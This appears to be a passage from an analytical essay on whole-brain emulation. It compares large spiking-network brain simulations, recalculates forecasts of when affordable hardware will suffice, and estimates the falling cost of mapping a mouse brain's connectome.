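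CerebroSim avoids much of this delay by bundling messages going in the same direction. It also sends most spikes early, while the processors are still calculating. It can do this because a spike takes time to travel along a nerve fibre, an average of 76 steps in this model. These two techniques, and the filtering they avoid, made the whole application 59% to 262% faster than a version using standard communication routines.

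Good scheduling saves time by having nodes calculate while data is being sent, so it helps less when they have little to calculate. When Feng and colleagues simulated half a brain on 9,216 nodes instead of 2,304, they got 93% of the ideal speed-up. At 18,432 nodes they got 71%, because each node had too little calculation left to fill the communication time. Doubling the nodes from 9,216 therefore made the run only about 1.5 times faster.

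### The cat-scale dispute

In November 2009 a group at IBM led by Dharmendra Modha announced a simulation that exceeded the scale of a cat's cortex, with 1.6 billion neurons and nearly 9 trillion synapses. It ran on Dawn, a Blue Gene/P supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory with 147,456 processors and 144 terabytes of memory. The network filled the machine, which had about 16 bytes of memory per synapse. The simulation used point neurons, with wiring generated from measured statistics of the cat's visual system.

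Henry Markram, who led the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate brain tissue in much finer detail, called the claim a hoax in an open letter to IBM's chief technology officer. His main objection was that IBM's neurons were points, without branches or realistic ion channels, and that the synapses were trivial too. He said anyone with a big enough computer could simulate a billion interacting points, and that the result was nowhere near a cat's brain.

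IBM was right that its network had more neurons and synapses than a cat's cortex, and fitting it on the machine was a real engineering problem. But "cat-scale" suggested that the computer was doing something a cat does, and nothing in the run supported that. Markram was right about this, though "hoax" seems too strong for a result that IBM's group had described in a technical paper.

His objection to point neurons is harder to judge, because nobody has settled how many compartments a simulated neuron needs. It also leaves out what looks like the bigger problem, which is that IBM's network did not reproduce the wiring of any actual cat's brain. Replacing every point neuron with a detailed, branched one would not have changed that.

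### The main runs compared

Four years later the Japanese institute RIKEN, with partners including the Jülich Research Centre in Germany, announced a slightly larger run on the K computer. The network had 1.73 billion neurons, connected at random by 10.4 trillion synapses. In 2024 a team from Fudan University in Shanghai matched the number of neurons in the human brain with a model called the Digital Brain.

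The table compares these with the later runs. "Point" and "compartment" are the two kinds of neuron model defined earlier. A dash means the paper or announcement described here gives no speed.

| Run | Neurons | Synapses | Neuron model | Source of the wiring | Machine | Computer seconds per brain second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM "cat-scale", 2009 | 1.6 billion | 8.9 trillion | Point | Statistics from the cat's visual system | Dawn, 147,456 processors | Hundreds |
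| RIKEN and partners, 2013 | 1.73 billion | 10.4 trillion | Point | Random | K computer, 82,944 processors | 2,400 |
| Fudan Digital Brain, 2024 | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | Point | Brain scans, filled in statistically | 14,012 GPUs | About 120 |
| Macaque visual cortex, 2025 | 4.13 million | 24.2 billion | Point | Tracing between areas, random within them | JUSUF, 32 GPUs | 15 |
| Leonardo benchmark, 2025 | 3.37 billion | 38 trillion | Point | Random | Leonardo, 12,000 GPUs | – |
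| Mouse cortex, 2025 | 9 million | 26 billion | Compartment | Atlas data on 86 regions, filled in statistically | Fugaku, 145,728 nodes | – |
| CerebroSim, 2026 | 86 billion | 100 trillion | Point | Brain scans, filled in statistically | LineShine, 18,432 nodes | – |
| Jülich human cortex, planned | 20 billion | 100 trillion | Point | Several regional models joined together | JUPITER | Not yet reported |

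The Fugaku run comes closest to what Markram was asking for, because its neurons are compartment models with branches and ion flows. This extra detail takes far more computation. Dividing each machine's sustained speed by its number of simulated neurons gives about 800 million operations a second per neuron on Fugaku and 280,000 on LineShine. That is probably why Fugaku, despite its size, simulated only a mouse's cortex, which has about an eighth of the neurons in a whole mouse brain, while LineShine could simulate as many neurons as a human brain has.

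Comparing speeds is harder than comparing sizes. The core of the LineShine run took about 2,900 seconds, but Feng and colleagues do not state how much brain time it covered. The K computer's result can be worked out, because RIKEN reported that one second of activity took 40 minutes:

$$\text{slowdown} = \frac{\text{computer time}}{\text{brain time}} = \frac{40 \times 60 \text{ s}}{1 \text{ s}} = 2{,}400.$$

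At that rate, a minute of brain activity would take 40 hours to simulate, and a day would take more than six and a half years. The network also had only about 2% of a human brain's neurons. Running a network 50 times larger on a machine 50 times larger would at best keep the slowdown at 2,400, since each processor would have as much work as before. To reach real time, programmers would have to spread the same network over many more processors or make each processor's work much faster. Communication between processors limits how much speed they can gain by spreading the network out.

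In *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025) simulated a one-square-millimetre patch of each of 32 vision-related areas in a macaque's cortex. Although the network had less than a four-hundredth of the synapses in the K computer run and used GPUs that did not exist in 2013, it ran on average 15 times slower than real time over ten runs. That figure varied by a couple of points with the network's activity.

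Fudan's simulation had a slowdown of 120, compared with 2,400 for a much smaller network, but the two programs did different jobs. Golosio and colleagues point out that the Digital Brain does not store information about individual synapses. A program that generates or approximates its connections keeps much less data in memory, and a program that has to store each connection may not reach the same speed.

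### What has run on JUPITER

JUPITER, at the Jülich Research Centre, is the first supercomputer in Europe to reach an exaFLOP/s. Markus Diesmann's group there plans to use it to simulate a network with 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, roughly the size of the human cerebral cortex. *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026) lists 23,536 GPUs in the machine, each with 96 gigabytes of fast memory. That comes to 2.3 petabytes, or 23 bytes per synapse for the planned network. The test on Leonardo used about 20 bytes per synapse, so the network should fit, with little memory to spare. The processors next to the GPUs have another 2.8 petabytes, but using that memory makes the simulation slower.

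The largest simulation in the December 2025 paper by Golosio and colleagues ran on 1,024 of Leonardo's GPUs and had 230 million neurons and 2.59 trillion synapses. The paper's figures for JUPITER are an extrapolation, but in press coverage the next month, Tangermann's *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer* reported that the team had already shown that a network of the planned size could run on JUPITER.

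The researchers extrapolated to larger networks by testing only how the network is built, not how it runs. Each process in their program can build its part of the network without contacting the others, so they could run four processes on a single node and have each build the share it would hold in a network spread over thousands of nodes. This shows how much memory a large network would need and how long it would take to set up. It can't show how fast the full network would run, because no spikes travel between processors in the test, and communication is the most likely bottleneck at that size.

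The same collaboration has run a larger simulation, with 3.37 billion neurons and 38 trillion synapses, in a test that used all of the Leonardo supercomputer. Villamar and colleagues presented the results in July 2025, and they report that activity stayed stable as the network grew. The network had about a sixth of the neurons and over a third of the synapses planned for the JUPITER simulation.

There is no published evidence that the full run has taken place. As of August 2026, the publication list for NEST GPU, the simulation software the group uses, had only one entry for that year, the journal version of the scaling paper. NVIDIA's *At ISC, JUPITER Shows What Exascale Science Looks Like*, a mid-2026 showcase of four projects on the machine, includes a brain-mapping project but not the cortex simulation. A chip maker's choice of highlights is weak evidence, and the team could have completed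 a run without writing it up.

Even a successful run would leave some doubt about whether it was "human-scale", because estimates of the number of synapses in the human cortex differ. Villamar and colleagues describe 38 trillion synapses as about 25% of the cortex's total, which implies a total of about 150 trillion. Golosio and colleagues, many of them the same people, describe 35 trillion as about 10%, which implies about 350 trillion. The JUPITER network would have two-thirds of the cortex's synapses by the first estimate and less than a third by the second.

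### What generated wiring can show

In every run in the table, a program generated at least part of the wiring. This is reasonable for testing the machine, because a processor has to store a synapse, look it up and deliver its signal whether the synapse came from a brain or a random number generator. A computer that can run 100 trillion generated synapses can probably run about as many real ones of the same kind.

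The Leonardo benchmark may be too hard in one respect. Any neuron in it could connect to any other, whereas many of the cortex's connections reach only a few hundred micrometres. Golosio and colleagues expect a realistic network to run faster if programmers place neighbouring neurons on the same processors.

Generated wiring makes things easier in other respects. LineShine's network is a good example because it was built from measurements of real brains. Feng and colleagues divided the brain into 19,968 small blocks and used magnetic resonance scans to estimate how many neurons each block contains and how strongly each pair of blocks is connected. There are about 400 million pairs, counting each direction separately, so each measured connection strength represents an average of 250,000 synapses. They chose the connections between individual neurons at random, following general statistics.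 A cortical block has nearly 900,000 neurons, and the scans contain no information about how any two of them are wired together.

Because the details are random, the program doesn't need to store them. Each time a neuron fires, the program can feed the same starting number into a random number generator and produce the same targets, strengths and delays. In a test covering 0.78% of the brain's regions, this and a more compact index together reduced memory use to 21.8% of the original. The method only works if the synapses start out random and never change, so it can't recreate a real brain's wiring or synapses that have changed through learning. Feng and colleagues left learning out of their model because they thought there was too little biological evidence to set its parameters across the whole brain.

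These runs barely address whether such a network computes what a brain computes. For the macaque model, Golosio and colleagues averaged their results over ten networks, each generated from a different random seed, which is good practice in a benchmark because any random draw will do. But a person whose synapses had all been redrawn at random would presumably lose their memories and skills, even if the overall level of activity looked normal, so a model that works equally well with any draw can't be a copy of a particular brain.

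Checks of these simulations against biology have also been fairly loose so far. Feng and colleagues plotted the spikes of 5,638 of their network's 86 billion neurons to illustrate that it could show both healthy and epileptic activity. They acknowledge an apparent mismatch between the output of spiking simulations and the signals that brain scanners measure. *Multi scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex (2025)* describes a more careful comparison, using a model with 3.47 million neurons and 42.8 billion synapses. At first, the model's activity did not match recordings from people. After the researchers strengthened the connections between areas relative to local ones, it reproduced both the firing statistics of neurons in the frontal cortex and the correlations between areas seen in brain scans.

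This is progress in understanding the cortex, and it suggests that getting the connection strengths right can matter more than adding neurons. But a good match is limited evidence that a model has the right wiring. This model reproduced averages and correlations with wiring that was still generated from statistics, so many different networks could presumably pass the same test.

Tangermann quotes Thomas Nowotny, a physicist at the University of Sussex, who draws the same distinction between simulating something the size of a brain and simulating the brain. The LineShine network meets the earlier minimal definition of emulation in its number of neurons and its neuron model, but it lacks an accurate connectome. Fruit fly models do use real wiring, but the fly's brain is far smaller.

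Running a real human connectome would also need software that the largest simulators don't yet have. Golosio and colleagues' program generates its network again before each run, so they list efficient loading of a complete connectome from a file as future work. An emulation would have to load and store every synapse individually, and update those that change with learning, so it could not use the method that cut CerebroSim's memory use by almost four-fifths.

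## When enough hardware becomes affordable

LineShine can hold a network with as many neurons as a human brain, but few projects could buy a LineShine. To date the year when one could afford enough computing, a forecaster needs the required speed $C$, the budget $B$ in dollars, the speed $M$ that a dollar buys today, and the time $D$ that this price-performance takes to double. If the doubling continues at a steady rate,

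$$\text{date} = \text{today} + D \times \log_2\left(\frac{C}{B \times M}\right).$$

The fraction is the shortfall, or how many times faster today's affordable machine would need to be. The logarithm converts the shortfall into a number of doublings. If the resulting date is in the past, the budget is already large enough.

### Dates at current prices

Epoch AI (2026), a research institute that tracks computing trends, puts the doubling time for AI chips at 1.7 years since 2023. It estimates that the average dollar spent on these chips at the end of 2025 bought 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations per second, a unit in which one operation on 16-bit numbers counts as 16. Dividing by 16 gives about 8.75 × 10^10 FLOP/s per dollar. This may be slightly too high because some of the newest chips score highest on numbers shorter than 16 bits.

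For a model that needs 10^21 FLOP/s and a project with $1 million, the formula gives

$$2026 + 1.7 \times \log_2\left(\frac{10^{21}}{10^6 \times 8.75 \times 10^{10}}\right) \approx 2026 + 1.7 \times 13.5 \approx 2049.$$

The table repeats the calculation for 10^19 FLOP/s, the top of the range suggested earlier for a minimal emulation, and for 10^21 FLOP/s, the figure for a model of every stretch of each neuron's branches. It also shows the dates for a program that reaches 1% of its machine's peak speed, since the largest simulations so far have reached only 1% or 2%.

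| Speed the model needs | Share of peak speed used | $1 million budget | $1 billion budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^19 FLOP/s | 100% | 2038 | Already affordable |
| 10^19 FLOP/s | 1% | 2049 | 2032 |
| 10^21 FLOP/s | 100% | 2049 | 2032 |
| 10^21 FLOP/s | 1% | 2060 | 2043 |

A tenfold error in the requirement shifts any of these dates by 1.7 × log₂(10), or 5.6 years. Sandberg and Bostrom, using the trends of 2008, estimated the shift at about five years and concluded that exact numbers were unnecessary. That is reasonable for a single factor of ten, but the requirements for the levels of detail that most of their workshop participants favoured differ by a factor of a million, which shifts the date by 34 years.

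An error in the doubling time shifts distant dates more than near ones, because it applies to every doubling. Epoch's 90% range for the doubling time is 1.4 to 2.3 years. On a $1 million budget, the hardware for a model that needs 10^21 FLOP/s and runs at 1% of peak speed is 20 doublings away, so it could become affordable between 2054 and 2072.

These prices cover only the chip and the card or module that carries it. If the servers, network and building double the total cost, every date moves 1.7 years later. The prices also exclude electricity. LineShine draws 42 megawatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026). At an assumed 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs about $4,200 an hour.

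### How Moravec's date moved from 1984 to 2030

In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recounted how his predictions of when hardware would be sufficient had changed over three decades. All the dates are for matching a brain's useful output, not for emulating one. The last column divides the required speed by the budget. Moravec gave no budget for the supercomputer in the second row, so the figure of about $100 million is an assumption.

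| When he made the estimate | Required speed (operations/s) | Budget | Expected date | Speed needed per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10^12 | A few billion dollars | About 1984 | A few hundred |
| Late 1970s | 10^12 | One supercomputer | Late 1990s | 10^4 |
| Mid-1980s | 10^13 | $10,000 | 2020 or 2030 | 10^9 |
| 1990s | 10^14 | $1,000 | About 2030 | 10^11 |

In 1974 transistor prices were falling a hundredfold per decade, and Intel had begun to sell a computer on a single chip. Moravec thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could connect a million of these chips within ten years. Colleagues found even his requirement of a million MIPS terribly pessimistic, because the computers available to AI researchers had been stuck at 1 MIPS for 20 years.

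By the end of the decade it was clear that nobody would fund an Apollo programme for AI. He reduced the assumed budget to what a weapons laboratory might spend on a supercomputer, which lengthened his forecast to 20 years. In the mid-1980s he stopped assuming a supercomputer too. His comparison with the retina raised his estimate of the computing power required tenfold, and he now asked when a $10,000 machine would provide it.

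In his 1990s revision, Moravec switched from scaling by neurons to scaling by volume, which raised the requirement tenfold again. He also cut the budget by a factor of ten. Together these changes required 100 times more computing per dollar, which should have delayed the date by another decade at the 1974 rate of improvement. But newer data showed prices falling faster, so the revision, published in 1998, gave a slightly earlier date, "in the 2020s".

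Over the whole period, the speed Moravec needed per dollar rose by a factor of about 300 million. His higher speed requirement accounts for a factor of 100, and his smaller budget for the remaining factor of about three million. If speed per dollar grows a hundredfold per decade, a 300-million-fold increase takes 42 years, which is nearly all of the slip from 1984 to 2030. His reasoning about hardware was more stable than his dates suggest, since the biggest change was in how much he expected anyone to pay.

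The same thing happened to AI researchers' own computers. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) quotes Moravec's account of their move from $10 million machines in the mid-1960s to $10,000 workstations in the late 1980s. Their budgets fell about as fast as price-performance rose, so the product $B \times M$ stayed flat for decades. A forecast that extrapolated prices and held the budget fixed would have wrongly predicted that the product would rise.

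His dates have held up well. Nobody tried the 1974 plan, and its cost estimate was probably too low. In the mid-1980s a 1-MIPS workstation cost tens of thousands of dollars, so a million of them would have cost tens of billions, although bare chips would have cost less. The date he forecast in the late 1970s was right. According to Bostrom, the fastest supercomputer in December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10^12 operations a second, and the US government had ordered one twice as fast for its nuclear weapons programme at a cost of $94 million.

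Hardware reached Moravec's mid-1980s target at least four years before he expected. Epoch AI calculates that NVIDIA's GB300 chip is about 37 times as cost-effective as its P100 was in 2016. That ratio implies that $10,000 spent on P100s would have bought roughly 2.4 × 10^13 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, more than double the target.

His last target, 10^14 operations a second for $1,000, was nearly met by the end of 2025, when $1,000 bought about 8.75 × 10^13 FLOP/s at 16 bits. If the trend has held, prices reached the target during 2026. However, data-centre chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, so nobody can buy just $1,000 worth. The result also depends on counting 16-bit operations. Epoch AI lists NVIDIA's H200 at 6.7 × 10^13 FLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic. At about $26,000 per chip, $1,000 buys 2.6 × 10^12, about a fortieth of the target. Gaming cards offer more 32-bit speed for the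 money, but price series such as Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) include only chips that developers use to train large AI models or that manufacturers designed for machine learning.

### The fastest machine and the $1,000 machine

Bostrom estimated when the world's fastest supercomputer would reach the required speed, whatever its price. He started from the 1997 record and assumed that speed would double every 12 or 18 months. That gave 2004 to 2008 for Moravec's estimate of 10^14 operations a second, and 2015 to 2024 for Bostrom's own upper estimate of 10^17, which allowed for simulating each neuron individually.

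Both forecasts were correct. IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10^14 by October 2005, and by June 2018 the fastest machine, Summit, had a theoretical peak of about 1.9 × 10^17 in 64-bit arithmetic. But the forecasts were for when the first such machine would exist, and Bostrom warned that AI researchers might need up to ten more years to get access to one. He also doubted that the trend had much predictive power beyond about 15 years.

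In a 2005 postscript, he calculated that simulating the whole brain at the level of detail planned for the Blue Brain Project would take about 2 × 10^19 operations a second, 200 times his earlier upper estimate. LineShine, the fastest supercomputer on the TOP500 list, runs at about a ninth of that speed in 64-bit arithmetic.

Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) put the requirement at 10^16 calculations per second and expected a $1,000 computer to reach that speed by about 2020. At the end of 2025, $1,000 still bought less than a hundredth of that speed at 16-bit precision. Even counting every bit-operation as a full calculation, $1,000 bought only 1.4 × 10^15 per second. On the current trend, a $1,000 computer would reach the required speed in about 2038.

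Kurzweil and Moravec assumed the same budget, but Kurzweil's estimate of the computing power required was 100 times higher. At today's doubling time, that difference adds 11 years. Kurzweil still predicted an earlier date because he expected the rate of improvement to keep rising, which it hasn't.

### The roadmap's two sets of dates

For each level of detail, Sandberg and Bostrom gave two years in which a $1 million machine would be fast enough. One extrapolates from supercomputers, whose speed per dollar they expected to rise tenfold every 3.7 years, and the other from ordinary commercial computers, which they expected to take 6.4 years for the same gain. The supercomputer dates, which later writers usually report, are 2019 for a spiking network, 2033 for an electrical model and 2044 for a model with chemistry. The commercial dates are 23 to 43 years later.

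The supercomputer dates contain a pricing error. They start from a 10^15 FLOP/s machine in 2008, which was Roadrunner at Los Alamos, and the roadmap's own appendix lists Roadrunner at about $100 million. The table's third column recalculates the dates for $1 million with the appendix's formula. The last column uses the formula above with 16-bit prices from the end of 2025.

| Level and speed in the roadmap | Supercomputer trend, as printed | Supercomputer trend, for $1 million | Commercial trend | At current prices |
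|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking network, 10^18 FLOP/s | 2019 | 2026 | 2042 | 2032 |
| Electrophysiology, 10^22 FLOP/s | 2033 | 2041 | 2068 | 2055 |
| Metabolites, 10^25 FLOP/s | 2044 | 2052 | 2087 | 2072 |

At every level the current estimate falls between the two trends. The 2019 date has failed, since $1 million bought only about an eleventh of 10^18 FLOP/s at the end of 2025. Even the repriced date of 2026 looks about six years too early, while 2042 looks about ten years too late. (These are the roadmap's printed speeds. With the corrections made earlier, 10^19 for the spiking network and 10^21 for the electrical model, the current dates become 2038 and 2049.)

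The commercial trend was a better forecast than this comparison suggests. It implies about 2.3 × 10^9 FLOP/s per dollar at the start of 2026, and the H200 delivers 2.6 × 10^9 in 32-bit arithmetic. Nearly all the improvement beyond the forecast came from chips that trade precision for speed. The supercomputer trend implies 7.5 × 10^11, almost nine times what a dollar bought even in 16-bit arithmetic.

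Sandberg and Bostrom also thought that a large project could rely on having a machine as fast as number 500 on the TOP500 list. Their formula for that machine's speed implies several hundred petaFLOP/s by now. According to Tom's Hardware, the actual speed in November 2026 was 2.857 petaFLOP/s, so the forecast was more than 100 times too high.

The roadmap forecast memory separately, and expected $1 million to buy the 8 petabytes for a spiking network by 2019. Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026) reports that Lux, a new machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, has 1.1 petabytes of fast memory on its GPUs and is one of two machines in a $1 billion deal. Ordinary memory costs less than GPU memory, but probably not by enough to make the 2019 forecast correct. A project has to wait until it can afford both enough speed and enough memory, so the dates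 in the tables above may be too early.

### Which operations count

Lux also shows how much a FLOP/s figure depends on numerical precision. It performs 3.17 × 10^17 operations a second on 64-bit numbers, 2 × 10^19 on 8-bit numbers and 4 × 10^19 on 4-bit numbers. The highest figure is 126 times the lowest, a difference of seven doublings, or 12 years in the formula. Two forecasters can therefore disagree by that much just because they used different figures from the same specification.

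A brain model may not work with the lowest-precision number formats. Near 65, the common 16-bit format can only represent values about 0.06 apart, so a program that stores a neuron's voltage as −65 millivolts loses any change smaller than about 0.03. A leaky integrate-and-fire neuron that is one millivolt from rest, with a time constant of 10 milliseconds, should move 0.01 millivolts toward rest in a 0.1-millisecond step. The program would round this change to zero, and the voltage would stay where it was. Programmers can avoid this by storing the distance from rest instead, or by keeping voltages in 32 bits and only the synapses in 16. An emulation could therefore benefit from some low-precision hardware, though perhaps not from its full advertised speed.

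The TOP500 ranks machines by their speed on a test that uses 64-bit arithmetic. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) reports that LineShine scored 2.198 × 10^18 FLOP/s. Four other machines exceed 10^18, and all five are above the mouse-based range but below 10^19.

The largest AI data centres are much faster on 16-bit numbers. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) cites an Epoch analysis that puts the combined computing power of the two biggest sites at 2.12 million NVIDIA H100 chips. That is about 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, twice what a detailed electrical model requires. At the average price from the end of 2025, the chips alone would cost about $24 billion.

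These comparisons assume that a brain model could use a machine's full speed. TOP500 also publishes results from HPCG, a test that depends heavily on fetching scattered data from memory. LineShine leads that ranking too, with 2.2 × 10^16 FLOP/s, or 1% of its main score. CerebroSim sustained 2.4 × 10^16 FLOP/s on the same machine. The close match may be partly luck, since it comes from a single simulation, but HPCG looks like a better guide to spiking networks than the main score. By that measure, no supercomputer on the list has reached even the bottom of the mouse-based range, 3 × 10^16 FLOP/s. At the same 1%, the two AI sites would together reach about 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, if programmers could get a spiking network to run across both.

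### Whether prices are falling more slowly

Whether progress has slowed depends on which earlier rate is used for comparison. Moravec thought that computers had doubled in capacity every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months in the late 1990s. Epoch's doubling time of 1.7 years is a clear slowdown from that last figure. But Sandberg and Bostrom fitted a single curve to the price of computing over several decades and found a tenfold improvement every 5.6 years, which is also a doubling every 1.7 years. When they fitted 20-year stretches separately, the doubling time ranged from about 1.1 to 2.6 years, so the current pace is ordinary by that record.

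Short periods are a poor guide to the long-term trend. Epoch AI found that price-performance rose by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to NVIDIA's Blackwell generation of chips. The institute's *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year* (Rahman, October 2024) estimated growth of about 30% a year, which means a doubling time of 2.6 years. At that rate, $1 million would buy 10^21 FLOP/s in 2062 instead of 2049. The estimates behind those two dates were published only about two years apart.

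Growth in supercomputer speed has slowed more clearly. Between Roadrunner in 2008 and LineShine in 2026, the top speed rose about 2,100-fold, or tenfold every 5.4 years, compared with the 3.7 years that the roadmap extrapolated. The November 2026 list has only 27 new machines, the fewest ever, and its combined speed grew by 4.4% in six months. Tom's Hardware attributes the shortage of new machines to AI data centres, which are taking most of the new hardware. The shortage is therefore weak evidence of how fast chips are improving, but a brain emulation project would still have to outbid AI companies for processors and memory.

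Memory speed may matter more than any of this. Sandberg and Bostrom found that memory access times took 18.9 years to improve tenfold, more than three times as long as the price of computing, and they warned that processors would spend more and more time waiting for data. If that gap persists, the speed a brain model can actually use will take longer than 1.7 years to double. Epoch's series wouldn't show this, because it measures only peak arithmetic speed.

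## When a brain can be mapped

The largest nervous system anyone has mapped completely is that of a male fruit fly. It has 166,700 neurons, according to MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026). A human brain has about 500,000 times as many. Microscopes can already resolve individual synapses, so when a human brain can be mapped depends mainly on how fast the cost of mapping falls. In existing estimates for mammals, most of that cost is human labour.

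### From tissue to wiring diagram

Technicians first fix the brain by soaking it in chemicals that hold its structure in place. They stain it with a heavy metal such as osmium so that cell membranes show up in an electron microscope, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick, and photograph every slice. Software aligns the images into a three-dimensional volume and traces each neuron from one slice to the next. People then proofread the result.

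Size makes each of these steps harder. To map one cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, researchers cut 28,000 slices and charted 200,000 cells and 523 million connections (The New York Times, 2025). A whole mouse brain is about 500 times larger. *The Mind of a Mouse* (2020), a proposal to map one, identifies even staining and cutting the brain without losses as a hurdle. A lost or damaged slice leaves a gap that the tracing software may be unable to cross.

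The software also makes mistakes in intact tissue. A split error breaks one neuron into several pieces, and a merge error joins two separate neurons into one. An emulation built on the uncorrected map would lack some real connections and include some false ones.

Proofreaders work until a map reaches a chosen level of completeness, often measured by how many connections belong to neurons that are well enough reconstructed. *Autoproof* (2025) describes finding every error in a whole reconstruction as intractable. The cost of a "complete" map therefore depends on the level the team chooses, and an emulation might need a higher standard than a map for studying circuits.

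### What proofreading costs

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the original worm map cost $16,500 per neuron, compared with roughly $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. They attribute the drop to faster electron microscopes and automatic tracing.

Mapping a fly brain still takes a lot of human labour. Proofreaders spent an estimated 33 person-years on the 2024 map of a female fly brain, according to UKRI's *First map of every neuron in an adult fly brain*, and the male map took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is 28 minutes per neuron for the female and 32 for the male. The male map also includes the nerve cord, so the two jobs differ, but these figures show no fall in labour per neuron.

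Mouse neurons take longer to trace because they are larger and branch more elaborately. *E11 Bio Releases PRISM Technology for Self-Correcting Neuron Tracing* (Payne, Sheridan and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which thoroughly tracing about 1,500 mouse neurons required more than a million manual corrections, or about 700 per neuron.

The best-known estimate for a whole mouse brain comes from *Scaling up connectomics*, a 2023 report by the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity. According to the report, proofreading would take about 100,000 person-years with the technology of the time, or nearly three hours for each of the mouse's 70 million neurons.

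Later accounts disagree about what this labour would cost. Asimov Press reports $7 billion to $21 billion for proofreading, while Zanichelli and colleagues give "upwards of $1 billion". Asimov Press' *Barcoding Brains* puts the whole project at $10 billion. Wellcome's summary gives the labour without a price. The price depends on wages. The $7 billion to $21 billion range equals $70,000 to $210,000 per person-year, a plausible cost for skilled staff in a rich country, but at $10 an hour the same labour would cost $2 billion. The dollar figures may therefore be one estimate of labour priced at different wages, so the person-years are safer to use in a forecast.

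*A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (Payne, 2024) adapts Wellcome's figures into a budget, with $300 million for imaging and $800 million for alignment and automatic tracing. Payne says proofreading accounts for more than 95% of the total, but that is true only at the top of the cost range. If proofreading cost $7 billion, its share would be 86%. His table also lists proofreading at $2 billion a year for 7 to 15 years, which comes to $14 billion to $30 billion and doesn't match the total beside it.

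### How the mouse estimate fell to $100 million

In 2026 Maximilian Schons, one of Zanichelli's co-authors, wrote in Asimov Press that there was now a path to a full map of a mouse brain in about five years for $100 million. The budget above is about 80 to 220 times larger. He cited better tracing software, expansion microscopy and protein barcodes.

The software is Google's PATHFINDER, released in 2025. It divides the images into fragments of neurons, proposes ways to join them, and scores how much each resulting shape looks like a real neuron. Its developers tested it on the axons, or output fibres, in a volume of mouse cortex. They reported a tenfold reduction in errors and estimated that proofreading a whole mouse brain could go up to 84 times faster.

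The 84-fold figure needs care. Asimov Press gives PATHFINDER's proofreading speed as 67,200 cubic micrometres an hour. For a brain of 500 cubic millimetres, that means

$$\frac{5 \times 10^{11}}{67{,}200} \approx 7.4 \text{ million hours} \approx 3{,}700 \text{ person-years}.$$

A later result from Google implies nearly the same total. Januszewski and Rieger (2026), in *AI-generated synthetic neurons speed up brain mapping*, cut PATHFINDER's errors by 4.4% by training it partly on artificial neuron shapes. They say this would save 157 person-years on a mouse brain. If labour is proportional to errors, the whole job would take about 3,600 person-years. Both totals are for the same software, so they aren't independent estimates.

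Multiplying 3,700 by 84 gives about 310,000 person-years, three times Wellcome's estimate, so the 84-fold gain must start from a higher estimate. Compared with Wellcome's figure, the gain is about 27-fold.

Expansion microscopy makes imaging cheaper. Researchers embed the tissue in a gel that swells in water and pulls the tissue apart evenly, making details too small for an ordinary light microscope large enough to see. E11 Bio, the non-profit where Payne works, expands tissue fivefold in each direction and resolves details of about 35 by 35 by 80 nanometres. Payne expects light microscopes to match the resolution and throughput of electron microscopes at a tenth of the cost. But fivefold expansion also increases the sample's volume 125 times. At the twentyfold expansion that Schons mentions, a mouse brain would fill about four litres and a human brain nearly 10,000.

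Protein barcodes make neurons easier to tell apart. E11 Bio injects a mouse's brain with a mixture of viruses, each carrying the gene for one of 18 marker proteins. Several viruses infect each neuron at random, and the neuron fills with the corresponding proteins. After the mouse dies, researchers stain the tissue for a few proteins at a time, photograph it, wash out the stain and repeat. In principle, 18 proteins give 262,143 combinations. In the pilot study, 80% of the cells had a combination that no other cell in the sample shared.

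If two fragments carry the same barcode, they probably belong to the same neuron, even across a missing slice. Payne and colleagues report that barcodes let the software trace a labelled neuron eight times as far before making an error. The baseline was single-colour images of the same kind, not electron microscopy or PATHFINDER.

The table applies these savings one after another. It uses the wages implied by the $7 billion to $21 billion range and assumes that an eightfold gain in tracing distance cuts proofreading labour eightfold. It also includes Payne's expectation that E11 Bio's tracing software will cost 10 to 100 times less to run.

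| Step | 2023 estimate | With PATHFINDER | Plus expansion microscopy and cheaper tracing | Plus barcodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imaging | $300 million | $300 million | $30 million | $30 million |
| Alignment and tracing | $800 million | $800 million | $8–80 million | $8–80 million |
| Proofreading | $7–21 billion | $260–780 million | $260–780 million | $32–97 million |
| Total | $8–22 billion | $1.4–1.9 billion | $300–890 million | $70–210 million |

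A cost of $100 million is possible on these assumptions, but only if every saving works and they all multiply. With PATHFINDER alone, the project still costs well over $1 billion, because imaging, alignment and automatic tracing total $1.1 billion. The figures in the barcode column are the least certain. Barcodes and PATHFINDER correct some of the same errors, so their savings may not fully multiply. Payne and colleagues suggest combining barcodes with methods like PATHFINDER, but they have not yet shown the result.

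### What has worked at the scale of a whole brain

Nobody has used any of these newer methods to map a whole mammalian brain. E11 Bio's pilot covered 10 million cubic micrometres, or one fifty-thousandth of a mouse brain. Payne and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that no one had traced neurons through even one millimetre of sliced tissue in all three dimensions. Damaged slices divided the cubic millimetre of visual cortex into separate chunks, so it doesn't contradict this.

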